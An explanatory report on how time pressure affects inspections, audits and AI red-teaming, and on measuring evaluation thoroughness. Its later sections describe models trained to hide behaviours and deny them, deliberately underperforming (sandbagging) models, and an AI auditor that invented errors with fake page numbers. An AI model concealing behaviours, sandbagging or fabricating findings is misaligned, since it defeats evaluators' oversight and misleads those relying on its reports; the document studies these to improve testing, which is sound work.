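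Software testing shows a similar pattern. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. Testers with a time limit found fewer defects in total but more per hour, as the search model predicts. One study found no statistically significant loss. Tight deadlines did more harm on algorithmic tasks, and the effect of pressure also depended on how much people knew about the work.

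Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied reviewing speed in two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The programmers reviewed their own work and recorded their time and mistakes. Those who reviewed more slowly removed a larger share of the defects, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers caught more than half of the defects in code. Because the programmers set their own pace, the study does not prove that slowing down a fast reviewer would help as much.

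The largest samples come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel and looks for growths while drawing it back out. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* covers 31,780 colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 7.7% of the quickest quarter of examinations and 36.5% of the slowest quarter. After adjustment for the patient's age, sex and bowel preparation, the predicted detection rate was 13.6% for a withdrawal of six minutes, 21.0% for eight and 28.2% for ten.

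The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The paper also estimates that each extra minute is associated with 14% higher odds of finding an adenoma, which would raise the 13.6% detection rate only to about 17% at eight minutes and 21% at ten. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*, a review of the field, cites an analysis in which each extra minute was associated with a 3.6% increase in the detection rate.

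Finding growths may also lengthen the recorded time, because doctors spend time examining and removing them. If those minutes are counted, successful searches will look slower even if slowness did not help. The six-minute minimum that professional societies recommend excludes removal time, for this or a similar reason. Careful doctors may also be both slower and better at recognising growths. According to the review, going beyond six minutes, particularly up to nine, can raise detection further, especially among less experienced doctors.

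### Workload and the end of the shift

Inspectors also find less as the day goes on. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed food-safety inspections of restaurants and other places that handle food. The sample covered 12,017 inspections of 3,399 establishments by 86 inspectors, according to barfblog's *Improving food inspections through effective scheduling*.

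The inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each additional inspection in a day, and 5.07% fewer when a visit might run past the usual end of the working day. If the two effects multiply, an inspector would cite about 9% fewer violations on the fourth visit of the day than on the first, and about 14% fewer if the fourth visit might also run late.

Ibanez and Toffel checked whether the decline occurred because inspectors leave the cleaner places until last, and concluded that it did not. Their data come from ordinary schedules, without random assignment, but this check makes a causal reading fairly plausible. They also cite a study in which healthcare workers followed handwashing rules less closely as their shifts wore on.

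The number of violations inspectors cited also varied with what they had found at the previous business. Each additional violation at one establishment was associated with 1.51% more citations at the next business the inspector visited. Inspectors also cited more after visiting a place that had got worse since its last inspection, but the 2017 paper found no corresponding drop after a place that had improved. Ibanez and Toffel suggest that a bad visit changes inspectors' mood and their expectations of other businesses.

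These results measure citations, not actual violations, so an inspector who cites more after a bad visit could be catching more or judging too harshly. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the published version of the study, interprets the extra citations as real violations that would otherwise be missed. It estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the effect of a bad previous visit doubled and the decline over the day disappeared.

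The Counter reports a separate estimate of 9.9% for removing the daily effects alone and puts the benefit at 19 million fewer foodborne illnesses a year. The illness figure is much less certain than the citation figure because it depends on how much illness each citation prevents. The remedies cost little and include a cap on inspections per day.

### Tight time budgets in financial auditing

Researchers have studied time pressure longest in financial auditing. An accounting firm gives its staff a programme of checks and a budget of hours for each client. Staff who can't finish in time mainly hide the problem either by marking a check as complete without doing it (premature sign-off) or by doing the work but leaving some of the hours off their time sheets (underreporting).

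Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, found that auditors used such shortcuts much more often as budgets became nearly unattainable. In a related paper from the same year, *The Operation of Control-Systems in Large Audit Firms*, they surveyed all the audit seniors, the staff who run the work at a client, in three of the six largest firms in Ireland. How attainable the budget seemed and how managers led their teams affected how often seniors took shortcuts, but the firm's emphasis on meeting budgets had no significant effect. Seniors who thought the firm's reviews of their work were effective reported fewer premature sign-offs.

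In 1999, Pierce and Sweeney put many of the same questions to 130 second- and third-year trainees at four of the then five largest firms in Ireland (*Auditor Responses to Cost Controls*, 2003). About 41% of those who received the questionnaire returned a usable reply.

| Response | Otley and Pierce's survey | 1999 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Work harder and report all the time, at least sometimes | 75% | 93% |
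| Get a larger budget, at least sometimes | 36% | 33% |
| Work unreported hours in their own time, at least sometimes | 54% | 37% |
| Move hours to a code that no client pays for, at least sometimes | 40% | 25% |
| Reduce the quality of the work to meet the budget, at least sometimes | 36% | 19% |
| Unreported hours, relative to hours properly charged | 10.9% | 5.4% |
| Never sign off a check without doing it | 40% | 28% |

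The first five rows describe how auditors reacted to tight budgets, and there behaviour mostly improved. But the share of auditors who said they never signed off a check they hadn't performed fell, and the average frequency of such sign-offs hardly changed. Pierce and Sweeney conclude that something other than tight budgets was also driving the shortcuts.

Boredom may be part of the reason for these shortcuts. *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices*, by Willett and Page, questioned newly qualified accountants in Britain about similar ones. *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe*, by Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues (2002), summarises the reasons they gave: budget pressure for 60.5%, work that seemed unimportant for 41.1% and boring work for 30.3%. More time would do little to address the last two reasons.

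Shortcuts were also more common in some kinds of work than in others. In the 1999 survey, 63% said that auditors at least sometimes signed off checks of a client's internal controls without completing them, and 26% said the same of checks on cash. For most kinds of shortcut, an auditor who took one was more likely to take others. But auditors who hid hours were no more likely than the rest to sign off checks they had not done.

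All these figures depend on people admitting to misconduct. In the 1999 survey, 24% of respondents said they signed off checks early at least sometimes, while 60% said auditors in general did. The true rate may lie between the two. Surveys also can't rule out that auditors who cut corners for other reasons blame the budget afterwards.

Arnold and colleagues ran a more controlled study. They gave a written case to 200 partners and managers at four large firms in seven European countries, and varied whether the auditor in the case had a history of missing budgets. That history raised the reported likelihood of hiding hours but not of premature sign-off. The design supports a causal claim about how experienced auditors respond to a hypothetical colleague's record, but it provides weaker evidence about how they behave on real audits during the busy season.

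### How hidden overtime shrinks the next budget

When audit staff finish their work in hours they don't report, the firm plans its next audit from false records. Arnold and colleagues describe a cycle in which planners base new budgets on the underreported hours, the budgets are too short, and more staff exceed them and underreport in turn. Planners shorten the budgets further when they also want to raise efficiency or satisfy clients who demand lower fees.

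Suppose a job always takes 100 hours and the first budget allows 90. The team works 100 hours but reports 90, so the manager thinks it met the budget and cuts the next one by 5%. The same thing happens every year.

| Year | Budget and reported hours | Hours worked | Hidden hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 100 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 81.2 | 100 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 77.2 | 100 | 22.8 |
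| 5 | 73.3 | 100 | 26.7 |

If the team had reported all its time in the first year, the manager would have seen an 11% overrun and had a reason to raise the budget. Instead, the records show staff meeting increasingly tight targets for five years. Even a manager who never trimmed the budget would keep it at 90 hours, because nothing in the records shows that the job takes longer. A firm that bases its prices on those records will also bid too little for similar work, and the contract will then fix the short budget in place.

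Staff have personal reasons to underreport their hours. Arnold and colleagues note that a record of meeting budgets helps auditors win promotion, so someone who reports the true hours may look slow beside those who don't. Firms also punish underreporting less than premature sign-off. Arnold and colleagues cite a 1991 survey of 150 junior auditors in the United States, in which 63% admitted to underreporting, for which firms enforced no penalty, and 21% admitted to premature sign-off, for which they could lose their jobs.

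In the example, quality suffers once the team can no longer work 27 unpaid hours and starts to skip checks. The evidence for this move to skipping checks is weaker than the evidence for the rest of the cycle. If individuals typically moved from hiding hours to skipping checks, the 1999 survey should have found the two together more often than it did. The shift could still happen across a firm over several years, which a survey taken at one time would miss.

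### Earlier deadlines

Deadlines may put more pressure on auditors than budgets do. Kelly, Margheim and Pattison's *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure* found that senior auditors faced deadline pressure more often than budget pressure, and most found it more stressful. Junior staff experienced both about equally often.

Better evidence on the effect of deadlines comes from the United States, where the Securities and Exchange Commission twice brought forward the date by which many companies had to file their annual reports. Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, found that the quality of reported earnings then fell, but only at companies where the new deadline shortened the time between the end of the financial year and the audit report. They interpret the fall as a sign of poorer audits.

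The regulator imposed the deadlines, so auditors and clients didn't choose them in response to their own problems, which makes a causal interpretation more credible than in the surveys. However, the measure of quality is indirect, since earnings can also become less reliable when the company's own accountants are rushed. The effect was stronger for the smaller affected companies. It was also stronger for the first deadline change than for the second, which may mean that firms adapted.

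Pressure on one client's audit can harm another's. *Unexpected Consequences* looks at smaller companies whose own deadlines had not changed. Their audits were worse when their auditors had many other clients with new, earlier deadlines, because the auditors moved staff and time to the urgent work. A study of only the companies with new deadlines would have missed this harm.

A public commitment can put pressure on an auditor even without a shorter schedule. Most listed companies in the United States announce their annual earnings before the auditors have finished. *An Investigation of Auditors’ Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* reports an experiment with audit partners and senior managers, who were less likely to recommend a correction once the company had announced its figures. The effect disappeared when the audit committee, the part of the company's board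 that oversees the audit, took an active interest in the accounts and contacted the auditors on its own initiative.

### When pressure does no harm

Kuutila and colleagues write that scarce time can make people neglect long-term goals, but can also stop them from polishing work beyond what anyone needs. They also cite the Yerkes–Dodson law, an old idea in psychology that performance rises with pressure up to a point and then falls. Such a law can fit almost any result unless researchers specify in advance where the peak lies.

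Expertise seems to affect where that point comes. In one study that Kuutila and colleagues cite, accounting professionals performed better under time pressure, while students performed worse. Experts may know which steps they can safely drop. Holstrom, in *Professional Skepticism and Time Pressure*, also cites earlier research that found time pressure improved audit quality, and research that found the opposite.

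Otley and Pierce's results are also consistent with a threshold. Shortcuts became much more frequent only as budgets became nearly unattainable, so a modest cut to a generous budget may do little harm. Managers have difficulty telling which kind of budget a team has, because unreported hours make an unattainable budget look comfortable.

### A randomised trial of payment and back-checks

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause serious pollution had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

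Under the old system, factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors therefore can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
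- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so that the average stayed at 45,000.

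To check how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of factories that had kept it. For fine particles in smoke, auditors reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit, and 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

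The package cut these false reports by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the factories with the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme or simply from auditors earning more. Some false reporting continued. For fine particles, 39% of the auditors' readings under the new system fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

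About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for extreme violations, so these factories had the most to fear from an accurate report.

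Some of the pollution results are weaker than the average effect. The drop in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was also not statistically significant. Part of the average effect comes from a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had long records of violations.

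### Why the trial can't separate the four changes

Every factory in the treated half got the whole package, so the trial shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed. Measuring that would have required separate groups with different combinations of changes, and 473 factories were too few.

The changes also depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks could keep the extra money and continue inventing readings. Back-checks alone would leave factories free to hire auditors known for leniency. Random assignment at the old fee would still not cover the cost of taking samples. An experiment that tested each change alone might therefore show little effect from any of them.

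Two comparisons give hints about the effects of individual parts of the treatment. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at treated factories rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to untreated ones. All treated factories got this change at once, so the estimate assumes that nothing else happened to them at the same time. Tentative evidence from the old system also suggests that auditors reported more accurately after a back-check at one of their factories, presumably because they realised that it could happen again.

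The higher fee probably made honest work affordable rather than acting as a large reward. The researchers estimated that an auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them would spend about 26,000 rupees more per factory, while the average payment rose by only 21,000. The whole reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of perhaps $7,300, though Duflo and colleagues call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

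### What carries over to AI testing

The findings on speed and fatigue apply most directly to people who read transcripts or judge answers. Someone who must read 500 transcripts in a day does much the same job as an inspector on a production line, and probably misses more problems in the late afternoon. The percentages from the inspection studies don't carry over to transcript reading, because they depend on the job. Automated judges don't tire, but they may repeat the same mistake on every transcript.

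Colonoscopy is a poor guide to how long a red team should search. A doctor who has carefully examined the whole surface of the bowel has little more to gain by continuing, whereas a red team can't exhaust the possible attacks on a model. Testers also learn as they go, so the later hours of a search may be more productive than the earlier ones. A fixed minimum for red teaming, like the six minutes for colonoscopy, would therefore need a different basis.

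The cycle of hidden overtime could easily occur in AI testing. Contractors base their quotes for a new engagement on the hours recorded in the last one, and under a fixed price nobody pays for extra hours. If testers worked unrecorded hours, a published figure such as the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1 would make a model look easier to test than it was. There is no sign that this happened in that case, and no public survey appears to have asked AI red-teamers about unrecorded hours. Premature sign-off is harder to define for red-teamers than for accountants. Much of a red team's work follows no written list of checks, so a tester may drop a promising lead and still have every listed check signed off.

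A developer that announces a launch date while evaluators are still working creates a situation much like the one in the experiment on early earnings announcements. The experiment suggests that evaluators might then be less willing to recommend a delay, even if they had as many days as before. It examined how auditors treated a problem they already knew about, so it provides little evidence on whether a launch date makes testers search less hard.

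The Gujarat trial gives good reason to think that who chooses and pays an evaluator can affect what the evaluator reports. But its auditors mostly failed to report pollution that an ordinary instrument would have shown, whereas a red team that misses a rare jailbreak may have been entirely honest. Back-checks work well for pollution because a second visit to the same chimney should give a similar reading, but a second red team testing the same model might find different flaws even if both teams worked carefully.

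Factories also cleaned up because an accurate report could lead the regulator to shut them down. A developer can often release its model whatever an outside evaluator reports, so more honest evaluations might change AI companies' behaviour less than more honest audits changed the factories'.

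## Ways to measure whether an evaluation was thorough

A back-check can't reveal a flaw that the red team never found, so evaluators have to estimate indirectly what the team missed. They can plant flaws and count how many the team catches, compare the findings of two teams, or check whether the team was still finding flaws when the search ended.

### Seeded flaws

To measure a catch rate, an organiser plants known faults, keeps the list secret and lets the testers work as usual. Briand, El Emam and colleagues trace the method in software to Mills, who planted artificial defects before testing began (*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, 1997).

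Suppose an organiser plants 20 flaws, and the testers find 12 of them, a catch rate of 60%, along with nine real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the nine are 60% of the real total, so there are 9 / 0.6 = 15 real flaws and six remain. This estimate is rough, because finding 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 39% to 78%, and so with a total of roughly 12 to 23 real flaws.

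Airports routinely use seeded flaws to test their screeners. X-ray machines can project the image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the picture of a real passenger's bag. The software then tells the screener that the threat was fictional if they flagged the bag, or that they missed it if they didn't. The airport learns each screener's catch rate under ordinary working conditions, and screeners get practice at spotting threats they would otherwise almost never see. AI evaluators could copy this most directly by slipping doctored transcripts into the pile that human reviewers read. A doctored transcript takes a reader a few minutes, whereas a red team can spend days on a flaw planted in a model when it could have been looking for real ones.

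Researchers have begun to test AI auditors on models with planted flaws. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 versions of an older open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. The behaviours included flattering every user and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

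The catch rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the investigator's sets of tools, it was 51% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and were trained less strongly against confessing. It was 22% for models that had learned it from example conversations and were trained more strongly against confessing. A team that found nine real flaws would estimate a total of about 18 flaws using the first rate and about 41 using the second.

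A catch rate also means little without a count of false alarms, because an auditor that reports nearly everything will catch nearly every planted flaw and leave someone to sort through the rest. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 flawed copies, for instance by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each, with instructions that did not mention planted flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed copies. It also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of the reports, and 60% of those failed. Most of the failures described something that existed in the model but was too small to count. About 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find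 in the model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) scores a team of evaluators on both its confidence and its evidence. The team, which has three or four people, must work out which models are deliberately underperforming. To win outright, it must assign at least a 90% probability of underperforming to every model that is and at most 50% to every model that isn't, and give evidence that a referee finds clear enough. Sheshadri and colleagues report that query access alone was not enough to identify the underperforming models.

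Planting known errors can expose rushed or overloaded checking that looks productive. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find those in 60 of them. It found 21 of 36 errors when it received papers one at a time or in small batches, but only 4 of 144 in the remaining batches. In those batches it also invented errors, such as a "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers for them, so a manager without a list of the planted errors would have seen what looked like a full set of findings.

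The study does not show that larger batches caused the collapse. The failed batches held eight papers each, and the model had found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven. The model also had to fetch the papers from the web, so it may have failed to open them.

### Why planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones

Organisers can plant only the kinds of flaw they can think of, and the planting may leave traces. Briand and colleagues cite the software researcher Musa's objection that planted flaws are much easier to find than real ones. If the real flaws in the first example were half as easy to find as the planted ones, the nine found would imply a total of 30, with 21 still missing instead of six.

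Traces are a particular problem in language models. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed a planted one, because of quirks in the documents used to train it. In *AuditBench*, one of the best tools had the model continue raw text. It raised the catch rate to 87% on some of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents, probably because it matched the way the researchers had planted the behaviour, but it gave little or no help on the hardest models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added by narrow extra training may be easier to detect than ones that emerge gradually.

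The bias could also run the other way, since a flaw that a model has been trained to hide may be harder to find than an ordinary one. Nobody yet knows which way of planting flaws best matches the difficulty of finding real ones in a leading model. A developer could instead give testers an old checkpoint with a real flaw that it has since fixed. That flaw would be natural, but it would still be one that somebody was able to find.

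### Overlap between two teams

Two teams can estimate the number of missed flaws without planting any. They can use capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked. In testing, the flaws the first team finds are the marked animals, and the flaws the second team finds are the second catch.

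The teams work separately on the same version of the model and within the same scope. Suppose the first team finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws appear on both lists. The second team found a share m/n₁ of the first team's flaws. If those flaws were no easier for the second team than any others, it should have found the same share of all N flaws in the model, so

m / n₁ = n₂ / N, which gives N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

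If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and six are shared, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29, so they missed about 21.

Small changes in the overlap make a large difference. With four shared flaws the estimate would be 75, and with eight about 38. The formula fails completely if the teams share nothing, because it then divides by zero. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which concerns citations within a mathematical proof, describes Chapman's version, which avoids this:

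N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In the example, Chapman's version gives 47. If the teams had no findings in common, it would give 335, which would mostly show that they had searched too little to support any estimate.

Shared habits make the estimate too low. *STAR* (2024), a paper on how to organise red-teaming, notes that red-teamers tend to drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, especially if they earn rewards for finding easily identified harms. Two teams with the same habits will find many of the same flaws, and the more their findings overlap, the fewer remaining flaws the formula predicts.

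Suppose a model has 60 flaws. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each of the 20 familiar ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 40 unfamiliar ones. On average, each team finds 20 flaws, and about 13 of these are found by both, so the formula gives a total of about 30. Together the teams find about 27 and would conclude that three or four remain. In fact about 33 remain, nearly all of them unfamiliar.

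Studies of software inspections support this. Briand and colleagues tried several versions of the method on requirements documents that NASA professionals had inspected and whose defects were already known. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For larger groups, they recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates and propose correcting them with a factor based on past experience. AI red teams have little such experience, because no one ever learns the total number of flaws in a released model.

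Some errors push the estimate up instead. If two teams divide the work so that one tests hacking and the other biology, they will find few of the same flaws, however thorough they are. The estimate also rises when a reviewer fails to recognise that two reports describe the same flaw. If the reviewer misses two of the six matches in the example, the estimate goes from 50 to 75. Matching is harder for jailbreaks than for software bugs, because two prompts that look nothing alike may exploit the same weakness.

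If matching is reliable and the teams had the same scope, a large estimate is more informative than a small one. An estimated total of 50 after finding 29 is a strong reason to continue, since the true number is probably even higher. But an estimate of 30 after finding 27 may be low only because the teams think alike.

Bounties could supply data for this method at little extra cost. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies it to crowdsourced software testing. It treats successive samples of bug reports as captures and uses the overlap between them to predict the total number of bugs. The estimate depends on duplicate reports, which otherwise mostly waste a bounty organiser's time.

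### When to stop repeating a test

Evaluators usually decide in advance how often to run each task, so they may keep repeating tasks whose results are already clear. AISI's free program optstop decides during the evaluation instead. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes how it works. The evaluator supplies the tasks, a planned number of runs and a target precision. After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that should contain the model's true success rate with 97% probability. It stops testing when either of two conditions holds:

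- Precision: the interval is narrower than the target, by default 5 percentage points from end to end.
- Stabilisation: the interval has almost stopped shrinking, even if it is still wide.

The program applies these rules to repeated runs of a single task and to whole groups of tasks. If neither condition holds, testing continues to the planned limit.

When a model almost always fails, its estimated success rate can look precise before enough trials have been run to observe a rare success. If the estimate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the uncertainty interval by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval has to shrink to 1 percentage point instead of 5.

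Pilditch tested the program in nine settings, using public benchmarks for mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing. Each setting had about 2,000 planned runs. The program would have skipped between 57% and 97% of them, and the scores at the stopping point differed from the scores for all planned runs by an average of 0.6 percentage points. In all nine settings, the reduction came from the precision rule or its equivalent for graded answers. The stabilisation rule, in its default configuration, would not have stopped testing early in any setting.

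The protection for rare successes did not affect those results either, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without protection, the program stopped after 120 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With protection, it continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. But in this test the protection applied below 10%. The default threshold is 1%, so with an early estimate of 2.7%, the protection might not have started in time.

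These savings don't carry over to open-ended attacks. The method assumes that evaluators choose the order of tasks at random, and Pilditch warns that choosing tasks in response to earlier results may make its decisions invalid. A red-teamer who learns from each refusal chooses tasks in this way. The program also measures how often a model succeeds, whereas a red team wants to know whether any attack works. In a simplified version of the calculation, about 350 failures in a row would satisfy even the stricter 1-point target. By the earlier detection formula, a flaw that appears in 0.05% of attempts has an 84% chance of going undetected in those 350 attempts.

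Evaluators can still use optstop on fixed tests and use the compute it saves for harder searches. AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests trying optstop on completed evaluations first, then running it in "shadow mode", where the full test continues and optstop reports what it would have saved. Optstop also records the reason for every stop, so a reviewer can check the savings.

### Whether results were still rising at the limit

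For tests with a token budget, McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a model's score was still rising when it reached the cap. If y is the percentage of runs solved within a given budget, the growth at the cap is

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

g is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model had succeeded in 40% of runs by 5 million tokens and 43% by 10 million, g would be 3 / 0.301, or about 10. McFadyen and colleagues describe growth below 1 as weak. The calculation needs only a record of how many tokens each success took, so it requires no extra runs.

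The threshold is strict, since a score passes only if it rose by less than 0.3 points over the second half of the budget. AISI's hacking tests had 71 exercises with five attempts each, or 355 runs per model. One late success among those runs gives a g of 0.9, and two give 1.9, so a single run can decide whether the model counts as still improving. Evaluators should therefore report the number of late successes along with g.

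A flat score can also be misleading. McFadyen and colleagues point out that limits on turns or running time can stop a model from making progress before it uses up its tokens. On AISI's simulated network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score levelled off, probably because the task was too hard for it. The score of the much stronger Mythos Preview levelled off after it had completed most of the steps.

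A red team can check whether it stopped too early by comparing how many new flaws it found in each half of its search. Several new flaws in the second half suggest that it did. Finding none is weaker evidence that the search was thorough, because it may mean that few flaws remain or that the team had run out of ideas.

### What a report should state

All these estimates depend on records that evaluators often leave out of their reports. Readers need figures on how much effort went into an evaluation to interpret a finding of no problems, though those figures would not prove that the evaluation was good.

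| What to state | What readers could otherwise get wrong |
|---|---|
| Working days of search, separate from setup and reporting | How much of the testing window went into looking for flaws |
| Number of people, their skills and their hours | Whether 70 hours came from experts or beginners |
| Number of attempts, who or what chose them, and any rate limit | Whether 1,000 attempts were 1,000 different ideas |
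| Token budget per attempt, other limits, and growth at the cap | Whether the model failed or ran out of budget |
| Versions tested, with dates and active safeguards | Whether the results apply to the released model |
| The testers' instructions | Which harms the testers were looking for |
| Planned tests that the team dropped, and known gaps | Whether silence about a risk means that someone tested for it |

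The 2024 survey of red-teaming by Feffer and colleagues recommends that reports identify significant areas of risk that testers knowingly left out. Their later study of instructions calls results "uninterpretable" without the instructions that produced them. Some organisations withhold their attack prompts to prevent misuse, but they can still disclose the number of working days and list untested harms. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, covers some of these disclosures, including the version tested and the elicitation methods.

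Readers can identify dropped tests only if the team wrote down its plan beforehand. Liu and Yang committed their plan and judging rules before training any model. Their paper lists seven changes they made before the first audit and two departures from the plan that they corrected afterwards. One of those departures was a planned comparison that their program had left out. A red team cannot plan every attack, but it can first record which harms and settings it means to cover and later publish what happened with each.

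### How each measure could become a target

Managers who judge a team by any of these numbers give it a reason to improve the number instead of the testing. Briand and colleagues point out that if managers expect a minimum number of defects per page, software inspectors may be tempted to find just enough to meet that minimum, whatever the quality of the document.

| Measure | How a team could improve it without testing better | Partial remedy |
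|---|---|---|
| Catch rate for seeded flaws | Learn the usual kinds of planted flaw and look for those | Change the kinds often and keep them secret |
| Estimated total from overlap | Share findings, or work from the same list of attacks | Keep the teams apart and record what each tried |
| Precision of a score | Choose an easy target, or add tasks with predictable results | Fix the tasks and settings before the run |
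| Growth at the cap | Set a turn or time limit that halts progress early | Report every limit and how many runs reached it |
| Hours and attempts | Work slowly, or send trivial variations | Have someone outside the team sample the logs |

Liu and Yang's study shows how much it can help to know in advance what kinds of flaw have been seeded. They wrote an ordinary script to look for the three kinds they had planted, and it found all 24 flaws, slightly better than GPT-6 Astra. A high catch rate from such a script would be little evidence that it could find a fourth kind.

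The overlap estimate can make worse testing look more thorough. In the earlier example, the two teams found 29 different flaws, and the formula gave an estimated total of 50. If they had compared notes and ended up with 12 shared flaws instead of six, they would have found only 23 different flaws, but the estimated total would have fallen to 25. The evaluation would have appeared 92% complete instead of 58%, even though the developer would have learned of six fewer flaws.

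## Ways to protect time and independence

Better measurement can show that an evaluation was rushed, but it doesn't give evaluators more time. The safeguards below add time or reduce the developer's control over who tests, who pays and when the work stops.

| Safeguard | Pressure it addresses | Who has adopted it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum testing window | Short access before release | Signatories of the EU's code of practice, in soft wording | Later releases, or tests of an earlier checkpoint |
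| Testing outside the release schedule | Launch dates | METR, with several developers | Staff time and access to secret systems |
| Payment and appointment by someone other than the developer | Low fees and fear of losing access | The European Commission, for its own evaluations | A separate budget and a pool of qualified evaluators |
| Authority to delay | Launch dates and competition | Developers, for some training runs in 2026 | Lost time against rivals |

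### The norm of 20 business days

The best-known minimum for evaluation time is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies that sign it promise their evaluation teams enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the tests. Appendix 3.4 gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most systemic risks and most kinds of test. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The appendix also calls for adequate staff, enough computing for long runs and reruns, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

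In the invented engagement, doubling the window to 20 days raised the chance of finding the rare flaw from 39% to 74%. The 20-day figure has no special significance, because a common flaw may take a morning to find and a very rare one several months.

The wording leaves developers a lot of room. Charnock and colleagues describe the 20 days as a requirement, but the code introduces them with "for example", and a developer could argue that a familiar test needs less. There are also exceptions:

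- Lighter tests that a developer runs during development don't have to meet the appendix's standards.
- A developer needs no outside evaluator for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.
- It also needs none if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

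Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, and Meta refused. The EU's AI Act is the binding law, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with it. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half the length in the code's example, but that doesn't prove a breach because the code's wording is soft and it allows exceptions.

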